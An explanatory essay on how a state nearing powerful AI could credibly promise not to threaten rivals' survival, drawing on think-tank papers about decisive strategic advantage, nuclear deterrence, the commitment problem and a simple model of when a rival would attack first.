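# How a state could show that it will not use advanced AI to threaten other nations' survival

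## What a promise of restraint is, and what it is not

In the debate over advanced AI and international security, restraint is a strategy for a state that may gain overwhelming power from AI. The state decides not to use that power to destroy its rivals or end their independence, and tries to give them good reason to believe this. The strategy is meant to keep a frightened rival from attacking before the technology arrives.

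Suppose Chinese intelligence concludes that an American company is a few months away from AI that does almost all mental work better than people can. The analysts cannot tell exactly how close the company is or what the systems will be good for, but they know the argument that a small lead may grow. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives a standard version: once one side automates AI research, each system helps to build a better one, the gap widens fast, and that side can use its lead to hamper its rivals' AI projects while it builds up an economic and eventually a military advantage. China has nuclear weapons and ways to attack a data centre, from malware to missiles. Its leaders can wait and hope that the United States means them no harm, or they can try to wreck the project now and risk nuclear war. In *Demonstrating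 Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that leaders who think their country's survival is at stake could find that risk worth taking.

The US government could face the same decision. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, divides the coming competition into four phases in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). In the second phase, one state is close to reaching human-level AI. Stokes advises the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from getting there. He recommends rehearsing the decision, but press coverage made his advice sound stronger. Strikes on Chinese data centres made the headlines of both Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, and the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心*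 (2026). Guancha also relayed the criticism that the idea uses a hypothetical technology as a reason to hit civilian infrastructure.

### Defining the promise

Patell and Guest use *powerful AI* for systems that outperform humans across most or all cognitive tasks, which several American companies openly aim to build. Other writers use *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), or *superintelligence* for something still more capable. These terms are not exact synonyms. AGI in Stokes's sense only has to match people on a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower standard than powerful AI.

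The rival most fears a *decisive strategic advantage*, a phrase that Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state has one if it can get its way against all others by any means of power and can keep that position indefinitely. A country that could win any war today but expected its rivals to catch up in ten years would have only a large lead. A country that could defeat a rival's army would also fall short if the rival's missiles could still destroy its cities. Experts disagree about whether AI could ever provide such an advantage, but a rival acts on what it fears, so the promise may be worth making either way.

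*Trampling* is Patell and Guest's word for using a decisive advantage to end another state's existence or sovereignty. By "existential threat" they mean a threat to a particular country, whereas much writing on AI uses the term for a threat to humanity. Conquest would count as trampling, and so presumably would a covert campaign that left a puppet government in charge, but growing far richer than the rival would not. A promise not to trample therefore covers less than what other states fear. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, describes states that dread subjugation "in economic, technological, and military terms". A Chinese leader could be sure that the United States would never trample China and still dread decades of having to accept American terms on trade.

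A *preventive attack* uses force, sabotage or cyberattack now to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. Strategists usually distinguish it from a pre-emptive attack, which responds to an attack that seems imminent. Writers on AI use these terms loosely. When Mazarr discusses "preempting" another country's AI progress, for example, he means preventive attack.

A commitment is a pledge to do something, or not to do it, in the future. A *credible commitment* is one that adversaries believe the state will honour. Game theorists set a stricter test, under which a pledge is credible only if keeping it will be the rational choice when the time comes. Even a sincere promise fails this test if its maker would then want to break it. Patell and Guest note that real governments may believe promises that fail the stricter test. Belief also comes in degrees, and the rival in the scenario need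 only feel safe enough that waiting looks better than war.

Patell and Guest define restraint as a strategy in which the United States would decide not to pose an existential threat to its adversaries, even if it acquired AI that "by default would allow it to easily trample them". They write about the United States throughout and leave open how other countries would have to adapt the idea.

A promise of restraint is a state's promise not to threaten another country's survival even if it gains the means to do so. Many states pose no threat to China's survival because they lack the means, and nobody needs a promise from them. The promise has to hold after the balance of power has tipped, when the rival may have no way left to punish a breach. Good behaviour today is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than it would be in an ordinary rivalry.

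The definition is unclear in one case. Engineers have proposed mechanisms in AI chips that would let a country run very capable systems while blocking particular uses, in a way others could check. A country that used them to keep its AI from ever yielding strategic weapons could be described as either holding back from using a decisive advantage or never acquiring one. Patell and Guest concede that the right description depends partly on how one defines the advantage.

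### Three other things called restraint

Foreign policy scholars have used "restraint" in another sense for decades. For them it is a grand strategy, a state's theory of how best to secure itself. Its proponents argue that the United States, protected by its geography and nuclear deterrent, should fight less, promise less to allies and rely more on diplomacy and trade. Erica Lonergan of Columbia University and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) apply this to AI in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (January 2026).

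Lonergan and Jensen have two main reasons for thinking that AI favours the restraint school. The first is that restrainers worry about a gap in power between the United States and a rival only if it grows large enough to endanger the American homeland, and Lonergan and Jensen do not think that China's pursuit of AI dominance does so. They expect several centres of AI power in the coming decades. The second is that they expect AI to change above all how countries produce wealth. They point out that the big technology firms' investments in AI infrastructure in 2025 were far larger than the national security budgets of most states. They therefore want the government to put economic investment before military spending by building data centres and cheap energy at home, loosening regulation, and finding partners for what the country cannot make or mine itself. China controls 98 percent of the world's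 gallium supply and processes 90 percent of rare earths, which in their view makes a strategy of trade restrictions risky. Drones could also replace some soldiers and allow a smaller defence budget.

Lonergan and Jensen admit that parts of this are in tension, since a turn towards home appeals to economic nationalists but AI companies want foreign data, talent and markets. For China's decision in the scenario, the problem is that the argument assumes nuclear deterrence will keep working and no country will pull decisively ahead. China's leaders are considering an attack because they doubt those assumptions. A smaller American army with the same combat power, much of it automated, would do little to reassure them.

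Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally pledge not to attack each other's AI progress, while both go on investing in it. He presents this as the opposite of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. His pledge would restrain the country that fears falling behind, whereas the one Patell and Guest have in mind would restrain the country that gets ahead. The two pledges would complement each other, and Mazarr adds in one sentence that states might show restraint in using new AI capabilities so as not to seem bent on subjugating others. He also thinks that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

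Finally, "restraint" can mean not building powerful AI at all. Patell and Guest exclude this from their definition, along with deliberately keeping the great powers' capabilities level, because both prevent a decisive advantage from arising.

A state can practise any one of the four kinds of restraint without the others. Suppose again that the United States is a few months from powerful AI. It could keep its bases in Asia, finish the system and hold plans for sabotaging Chinese laboratories, yet give China solid grounds to believe that it would never end the Chinese state. That would be restraint only in Patell and Guest's sense. It could instead satisfy only the grand strategists by bringing its troops home from Japan and South Korea, while spending the savings on data centres, refusing to rule out sabotage and saying nothing about what it would do with a decisive advantage. It could sign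 Mazarr's pledge but keep its alliances, race to finish the system and still not say how it would use a decisive advantage. Or it could stop building but keep its forces abroad and make no promises. It might well then become more inclined to attack Chinese data centres, because it would have given up the option of staying ahead of China by building.

In practice, a state's restraint in its current military operations affects whether others believe its promise of restraint with advanced AI. Lonergan and Jensen observe that American military operations seem to be increasing, and mention overseas raids and threats of land grabs in the first year of the second Trump administration. None of this breaks a promise not to trample China, but a Chinese analyst trying to predict how the United States would behave with far more power will look at how it behaves now.

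### Companies build the systems

The argument so far treats the United States as a single actor, but private companies are building powerful AI, not the American government. One might therefore object that a promise from the government is irrelevant.

Patell and Guest reply that the government would presumably be the one to threaten other nations, and that it can buy what it needs. It may also draw closer to the companies as the technology matures. Rivals may believe the two have close ties even if they don't. Patell and Guest cite research by W. Xiao of Columbia University on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed the best human players of the board game Go. Xiao found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power, although DeepMind was a London laboratory inside a private company.

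Events in 2026 have mostly strengthened this reply. Biddle (2026) obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit and reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each signed a deal worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". Those prototypes became the basis of tools that now run on the military's classified networks. In March 2026, during open hostilities with the United States, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was struck because it supported American military and intelligence operations. The strike was wartime retaliation rather than an attempt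 to stop an AI project, but Iran treated a company's buildings as part of the American war effort.

A company's refusal to let its systems be used to threaten other nations' survival may not restrain a state, which can turn to other suppliers. Anthropic would not relax its limits on using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the Trump administration designated it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of federal contracting. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that the Pentagon then made deals with other firms that appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. By September, the department was about to finish moving its classified work elsewhere, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial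 Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

Anthropic had some power. In late October, Toh and Mullins still found it unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement. But a supplier that can cause months of inconvenience cannot guarantee another country's survival, and Anthropic's two red lines were about other matters.

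The objection still has some force. If companies hold the most capable systems, the government has to show that it controls those companies well enough to make promises on their behalf, and such a public quarrel does not help. China would have less trouble showing this, since the Communist Party can steer Chinese firms more directly. For the same reason, China's rivals would find it harder to believe that a Chinese company's self-imposed limits could bind the state.

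### Whether reassurance is a concession

Some readers will dislike the whole idea because it seems to give an adversary something for nothing. Patell and Guest answer that the promise benefits the state that makes it. A preventive war against a country of roughly equal strength would do enormous damage even to the winner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China would have a 10 percent chance of attacking if it were not reassured and a 6 percent chance if it were. The promise then lowers the risk of a war between nuclear powers by 4 percentage points, which spares the United States an enormous amount of expected harm. In exchange, the United States gives up the ability to trample China, which is a small loss if it never wanted to do that.

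The Cold War offers a partial precedent. The United States at times shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war against the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union could retaliate throughout, so American planners were giving up an advantage they might never have secured. A promise about AI has to hold when retaliation may no longer be possible.

A state may want the ability to overwhelm other nations without ever meaning to use it, because the possibility makes them more willing to concede in negotiations. Giving up that leverage is a real loss, and it would matter more to a government that saw little danger of attack. But the leverage works only to the extent that a rival is afraid, and that fear might lead the rival to strike first.

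The harder problem is limiting what adversaries can demand. Patell and Guest themselves worry that a state able to bind itself invites its adversaries to extort further commitments, and they would confine the promise to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. Even that limit needs careful wording. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, so its negotiators could describe American help in defending the island as a violation of Chinese sovereignty and ask that the promise rule it out.

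## Whether AI could let one state overpower a nuclear-armed rival

China would still have its nuclear weapons on the day an American company finished building powerful AI. For that AI to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage over China, four things would have to be true:

1. The United States gets powerful AI well before China does.
2. Its lead then grows, because AI speeds up AI research.
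3. The lead turns into military power that the United States can actually use.
4. That power either prevents nuclear retaliation or lets the United States survive it.

The claim fails if any one of the four statements is false. The chance of a decisive advantage is therefore q = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄, where each p is the chance that one statement holds, given that the ones above it do. With invented values of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, q is about 3 percent. Experts disagree most sharply about p₄, and raising it alone to 0.5 makes q about 17 percent.

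### A lead that grows

The United States seems to be ahead in AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, judges that China trails in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots, and in the hardware that runs them. Oscar Delaney, who wrote the IAPS article on deterrence, points out that the size of the gap between the two countries' systems is what matters, since passing some threshold a week early would mean little. A follower can keep that gap small by stealing trained models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Delaney records the counterpoint that China has less computing power, so it might fall behind even with identical models.

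Faster research also turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in technology. Suppose China stays six months behind. If AI makes research go ten times as fast, those six months contain as much progress as five years did before.

AI already does some AI research. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, reports that a system from the company Sakana AI wrote a paper on its own and a workshop accepted it. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle are arguably already visible, because so much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. But a laboratory also needs chips, electricity and time for large experiments. Chinese laboratories can automate their research too, which would limit how far the gap widens.

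Nobody can measure the gap in AI capability with much confidence. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. If American companies did not release their strongest models, a Chinese analyst who compared only released systems would underestimate the American lead, unless Chinese laboratories also held theirs back.

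### From better models to military power

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, makes the best-known argument that such a lead would bring military dominance. In its account, superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, so its owner could keep producing new weapons faster than rivals could counter them. The lesser advantage it describes, "subnuclear dominance", would let a state subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also cancel the rival's nuclear deterrent. For example, sensors might expose missile submarines, AI might locate every mobile launcher, or a missile defence might stop a retaliatory strike.

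Only a strategic monopoly would count as a decisive advantage, since subnuclear dominance leaves the rival able to retaliate.

Mazarr doubts that either kind of superiority would arrive in one leap. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", with large gains in some fields and small ones in others. Biology and strategic decision-making, for example, involve so many interacting causes and so much chance that greater intelligence may not bring proportionate results. Even where AI helps a great deal, validating discoveries and manufacturing goods can take years. He concludes that no single moment would let one state impose absolute hegemony. Katzke and Futerman (2025) likewise observe in *The Manhattan Trap* that if AI spread through economies as gradually as Industrial Revolution technologies did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military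 advantage.

The political scientist James Fearon describes the same delay within an army. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he imagines that AI produces a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work. People would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small design questions and teach soldiers to use the drones, and those people have conflicting interests and keep information to themselves.

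These arguments are stronger against a sudden victory than against a slow one. A lead that takes five years to mature could still be decisive if the rival can't use those years equally well. Some capabilities also don't need factories. Generous and colleagues point to problems where answers are cheap to check, such as finding algorithms that break codes. They estimated that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new factoring algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. The search may be worth the money even if almost all of those attempts fail.

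Suppose an American company found a weakness in a widely used cipher this way and told only its own government. The United States would then have a strategic capability, gained through software alone, that other governments would lack until they found the weakness themselves. It could help American spies read a rival's messages and perhaps even work out where the rival keeps its forces. But destroying all of the rival's missiles within minutes would require far more than reading its messages.

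### Why a disarming strike is so hard

Fearon's main argument, which follows the strategist Thomas Schelling, is that nuclear weapons transformed war because a country can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army. His example is North Korea, which has a minuscule economy and less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's. Before 1945 a determined great power could have overrun such a country unless another great power protected it. Today North Korea's nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite having thousands more warheads, has not even forced it to stop building its own. If North Korea can hold out against countries with such larger economies, AI-driven growth, however fast, would not by itself let the United States conquer China.

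Fearon compares war between great powers before the nuclear age to wrestling, where the stronger and more skilful side wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid the side with the better army, and a government fighting for its country's existence would presumably accept a very high risk.

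An AI-enabled state could escape retaliation only by destroying its rival's nuclear forces before they launched, or by stopping nearly everything they launched. Strategists sometimes call the first option a "splendid" first strike. It would require hitting several submarines, missile-carrying trucks, bombers that may be in the air and warheads in deep bunkers, all at the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to perform as planned. If, to use invented numbers, the strike had 1,000 independent steps and each was 99.9 percent reliable, every step would work only about 37 percent of the time.

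Backup systems would improve those odds, but Fearon's deeper objection is that nobody could know what the odds were. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it run every day, but a disarming strike would happen once, against an enemy trying to stop it, and could not be rehearsed under real conditions. AI could run better simulations, but the attacker would have no way to check their assumptions.

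In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment argue that even a first strike that was 95 percent effective would not change the stakes. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay on AI and deterrence, puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, so a strike that destroyed 95 percent of them would leave about 30.

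Fearon also draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, whose book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) concerns sensor fusion, which combines readings from many instruments into one picture of where everything is. An attacker hunting missile launchers must work out which radar echo, heat trace and radio signal belong to the same truck, and which belong to a decoy. Geist argues from theoretical computer science that this problem can become too large for any computer, even a quantum one, to solve, and that the defender can always make it harder by adding decoys. Such results often apply to exact answers in the worst case, so an attacker with good approximations might do better than Geist expects. But if an approximation missed even one submarine, that submarine could destroy several of the attacker's cities.

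Some information is unavailable to an AI, however intelligent it is. If a general picks a line of attack by flipping a coin in a private room, the AI cannot know the choice before the order goes out. A submarine captain could likewise choose patrol routes with dice. This would prevent an AI from predicting the route, but it would not hide the submarine from a sensor that passed overhead.

Fearon argues that a cyberattack that kept a state from sending orders to retaliate would disarm it only for a while, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also disconnect their command systems from outside networks, and protect the remaining radio links with encryption and printed tables of random codes. A mathematical discovery would not break these tables, because they don't depend on hard mathematical problems.

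Fearon admits that he has no answer if AI can brainwash generals or heads of state. He thinks discussion becomes pointless if we assume AI can do anything physics allows. Setting such powers aside is fair as a rule for making policy, but Hendrycks and colleagues include "unknown unknowns" on their list of possible superweapons, and nobody can rule those out by showing that the familiar methods are hard.

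### Getting past a missile shield

Fearon thinks a near-perfect missile defence is even less likely than a disarming strike. The rival can use missiles that change course unpredictably, or surround its warheads with decoys. It can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and Fearon asks why they could not bring in small nuclear devices too. Russia, worried about American missile defences, has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross long distances on its own. If AI made the oceans transparent, states could move their missile submarines into large lakes such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

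*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) makes the most detailed opposing case. It combines the two routes that Fearon mostly examines separately: a first strike to destroy most of the rival's weapons, and a missile shield to stop the rest. If the strike left 30 Chinese warheads and the shield stopped 90 percent of them, three would get through. That would still be a catastrophe, but much closer to what a reckless government might accept.

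Pimpale argues that such a plan has been physically possible but too expensive. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, laser satellites might spot even a stationary one in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow it. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads and so cause little fallout, which would weaken the moral taboo against striking first. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s by automating the engineering and paperwork. A rival without that advantage would pay more for each new missile than the leader would pay to neutralise it.

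Pimpale's figures don't fully support the tenfold drop in costs he predicts. At the two American rocket companies he examines, research takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales take another 21 or 22 percent. Even if AI made all of that free, costs would only fall to between 31 and 51 percent of today's total, so production would have to become far cheaper too. He has some reason to expect this, since an instrument that costs a satellite builder more than $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But his example, in which an interceptor becomes cheaper than a $1 million missile, assumes a hundredfold drop in the interceptor's price, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold drop would only make the interceptor cost as much as the missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys. A shield in space also needs far more than one interceptor per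 missile, because it has to cover every possible launch site. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts the number at more than 1,600 for a single North Korean missile.

Speed is a better objection to Fearon's argument than cost, because his countermeasures take time to build. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade. A paper from OpenAI describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and the last of those submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. This thought experiment is not a forecast, but it shows how a sound countermeasure could arrive too late. Still, Generous and colleagues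 end up fairly close to Fearon's view. They think a country that kept inventing different ways to retaliate could probably always hit back hard enough, at the risk of starting an arms race.

All of this makes a disarming strike on China unlikely. China also has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces while the United States prepared. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* agrees, but is less confident about Russia, which has many warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, and about the small nuclear powers. The essay also describes a slower route, in which the leading state never attacks the arsenal but makes a series of demands, each too small to justify nuclear war, until its rival has little independence left. Fearon would answer that a state can threaten nuclear use over anything it considers vital, but it has to recognise the vital demand when it comes. If China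 were instead trying to disarm the United States, it would face a much larger arsenal. It would not need to find mobile launchers, since the United States has none, but it would still have to find the submarines.

Patell and Guest take their definition of a decisive advantage from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates, who also considers such an advantage unlikely, even for a state that alone possesses powerful AI. That state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold.

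### What leaders believe

Chinese leaders will act on their own estimate of q, and the evidence about their views is mixed. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that Chinese experts worry that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. But Mazarr finds that, according to most reports, they see no moment of profound disadvantage approaching and expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China as a great power. This is one researcher's judgement, and it assumes that Chinese awareness of the issue will grow. He adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.

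A rival cannot see the facts that might settle the question. Chinese planners can't be sure what American laboratories have built or how well American sensors would find their submarines, and if they are cautious they will assume the worst. That fear can do damage even if no state deliberately attacks. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear powers that doubt their ability to retaliate to be more likely to adopt AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed.

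Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends less on the real pace and effects of AI than on what decision-makers believe about them. Leaders who expect to lose their deterrent may consider a preventive attack even if the weapon they fear could never work. So even if the United States were incapable of disarming China, Chinese leaders would still have to be convinced of that.

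## When a rival would attack first

Chinese leaders who still feared an American decisive advantage could negotiate before considering an attack. The obvious deal would let the United States finish its AI if it promised to leave China independent. Both countries might prefer that deal to war and still end up fighting because of what political scientists call the commitment problem.

### Why two states can fight over a deal they both want

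James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* starts from the puzzle of why states fight at all, since war destroys things that both sides value and some settlement should therefore always leave both better off. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it and would lose 10 points in the fighting, whoever won. Each can then expect 40 points from war but would get 50 from an even split, so they should agree on something close to that.

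Fearon gives two main reasons why rival states might fight even when a deal would leave both better off. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a motive to exaggerate that strength. AI makes this worse, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what is running inside it.

The other reason applies even if both sides agree on all the facts. Suppose AI will raise the first state's chance of winning to 95 percent next year. The second state would then expect to lose 5 points by fighting, so it would have to accept whatever the first state offered, even nothing. An even split signed today would last only as long as the first state chose to honour it. The second state can get 40 points by fighting now, so it fights if it expects less than that from the first state later. The first state then also gets 40 points instead of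 50. It would gladly have promised the even split if it could have bound itself to keep the promise.

This is the commitment problem. Patell and Guest cite a 2006 article by Robert Powell as the standard demonstration that a shift in power can make a bargain fail even when both states are fully informed. The rising state could try to compensate the other in advance for what it stands to lose. That works when the shift is small and slow, but if the coming shift is large and fast, the rising state may have nothing to offer now that would be enough.

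### A rule for the rival's decision

Patell and Guest model this problem as a small game. China must decide whether to attack without knowing whether the United States is restrained or aggressive. If China attacks, it loses c, the loss from war. If it waits, the United States gains a decisive advantage. The United States then either leaves China alone, in which case China loses nothing, or uses the advantage against it, in which case China loses a larger amount, V_B. In one version, a restrained United States may turn aggressive by the time it has the advantage. China then waits only if the probability of that change is no higher than c/V_B.

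The game takes for granted that the advantage will arrive and that an attack would prevent it. A simple extension replaces both assumptions with probabilities, as Chinese leaders estimate them. As before, q is the chance that the United States gains a decisive advantage if nobody interferes. Let t be the chance that it would then trample China, and s the chance that an attack prevents the advantage. On average:

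- waiting costs China q × t × V_B
- attacking costs China c + (1 − s) × q × t × V_B

The second line includes the danger that remains if the attack fails. Subtracting one line from the other shows that China attacks only if s × q × t × V_B, the harm it expects to prevent, is greater than c, the cost of the war.

Now let V_B be 100 and c be 20, so that Chinese leaders think losing their country would be five times as bad as the war. These numbers are invented, like all the others used with the rule below. The highest t that China would tolerate is c / (s × q × V_B):

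| Chance of a decisive advantage (q) | Chance that an attack prevents it (s) | Highest tolerable chance of trampling (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 100% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 17% | 100% | Any: attacking never pays |

Restraint is much easier in the third row than in the first. If Chinese leaders begin 90 percent sure that the United States would trample them, American promises have to bring that figure down to 20 percent in the first row but only to 80 percent in the third, which some fairly weak measures might achieve. Patell and Guest make the same argument without these numbers, noting that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that it would want to use one for trampling. The first two doubts lower q and the third lowers t.

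Uncertainty reduces the risk of war when a rival would otherwise feel sure that an American advantage is coming, but in other cases it can raise the risk. If Fearon is right that AI will not overturn nuclear deterrence, the true q is low, and a well-informed China would be in the bottom row. Confusion that raised China's estimate of q to 50 percent would make war more likely.

Reassurance may also need to last only a few years. Patell and Guest observe that a rival may expect to catch up in AI or gain some other strategic advantage. A temporary advantage is not strictly decisive, but the rule still works if q is the chance of a period in which the United States could trample China. If the risk of trampling is 5 percent a year, it comes to about 19 percent over four years, just inside the limit in the first row, and 79 percent over thirty years. Under this rule, China would wait if it expected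 to catch up in four years, but would attack first if it expected to remain behind for decades.

The attacker's loss, c, depends on the kind of attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller distinguishes a large military strike, which would be obvious, from cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations, which might stay hidden and so escape retaliation. Suppose China would lose only 2 points by launching a cyberattack, but the attack has a 20 percent chance of working. With q at 50 percent, China would try it once t rose above 20 percent, compared with 80 percent for the missile strike in the third row. A promise good enough to prevent an air raid could therefore fail to prevent sabotage, and sabotage could still lead to war if the United States found out who did it.

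### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats the decision as now or never, but China could wait and learn more. Suppose q and t are both 50 percent and an attack is sure to work. Attacking now prevents an expected loss of 25 but causes a loss of 20, for a net gain of 5. Now suppose China will know in six months whether the American project is going to succeed. Half the time it will, and attacking then would gain 30; otherwise, China can stay at peace. Waiting therefore gains 15 on average, compared with 5 for attacking now.

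That result depends on the attack still working in six months. If its chance of success fell to 50 percent by then, waiting would be worth only 2.5, and China would do better to attack at once. A promise of restraint is therefore more likely to work if China also believes it will have time to react later. IAPS thinks China probably would have time if AI took months or years to become superintelligent. A sudden breakthrough in algorithms could catch China off guard, though such a breakthrough would be surprising after such steady progress.

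A failed attack would also make its victim more hostile. Suppose the advantage is certain to arrive unless an attack prevents it, an attack has a 50 percent chance of doing so, and t is 50 percent. The basic rule favours attacking, because an attack would prevent an expected loss of 25 and cause a loss of 20. But if a failed attack raised t to 90 percent, attacking would prevent an expected loss of only 5, so the rival would do better not to attack.

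The rule also includes the risk of nuclear escalation in c without showing it separately. A cost of 20 could stand for a conventional war that costs 10 plus a 10 percent chance of a nuclear exchange that costs 100. If that chance rises to 30 percent, c becomes 40, and in the third row of the table China would never attack, whatever it thought of American intentions. Nobody in a crisis could reliably tell 10 percent from 30 percent, so two sensible advisers could use the same rule and give opposite advice.

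Finally, leaders do not decide by average losses alone. A cautious leader might accept large losses to avoid a small chance of ruin, but here both choices carry that chance, so it is not clear which one a cautious leader would prefer. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an online essay, suggests that leaders may value their nation's sovereignty very highly, either from conviction or for fear of seeming unpatriotic. This would raise V_B in the rule. Doubling it to 200 would halve the tolerable risk in the first row, from 20 to 10 percent.

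China might also fear the AI itself. Mazarr mentions the worry that superintelligence would threaten all of humanity. An American promise not to threaten China's survival would not reduce that danger, but the United States would face it too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding risks such as misuse and loss of control to game models of the AI race could create conditions for cooperation.

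### How likely an attack is

Researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive war over AI is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Zachary Burdette and three colleagues at the low end. In a 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Burdette's group describe six ways AI could start a major war, but think it probably won't start one.

Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach the same view in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for RAND. They set out the variables that make preventive war more or less tempting and apply them to three scenarios. Even granting that technology may keep advancing rapidly towards AGI, they judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. The rule helps to explain why. An attack makes sense only if leaders expect a huge shift in power, think they can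 stop it and can bear the losses from trying. If q, t and s are each 50 percent, their product is only 12.5 percent, so China would have to lose less than an eighth as much from the war as it would if the United States trampled it.

Uncertainty can also hold leaders back, which the rule does not capture. According to a RAND abstract reposted in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF), not knowing what AGI will do might make the pressure to attack especially strong. But it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is.

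Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that has AGI knows what it stands to lose, and may have better means of attack than a state that is behind. So China has to worry about a second kind of American attack, a strike on its laboratories to stop it from catching up. A promise not to end the Chinese state would not rule out such a strike. If China is staying calm only because it expects to catch up in four years, an American campaign to keep it behind would remove its reason to wait.

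RAND has also studied such decisions in a crisis exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs in which participants advised the US president. American intelligence first told them that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company announced that it had reached what it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support.

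Participants who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. They also considered more seriously options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable. Those who worried more about AI safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Beliefs about q and the dangers of AI shaped participants' advice, much as the rule would predict.

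The participants were advisers in a game, and an "aggressive" response did not necessarily mean an attack. They often recommended racing, through investment and looser energy regulation. The exercise also cast Americans as the frightened side, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders would do.

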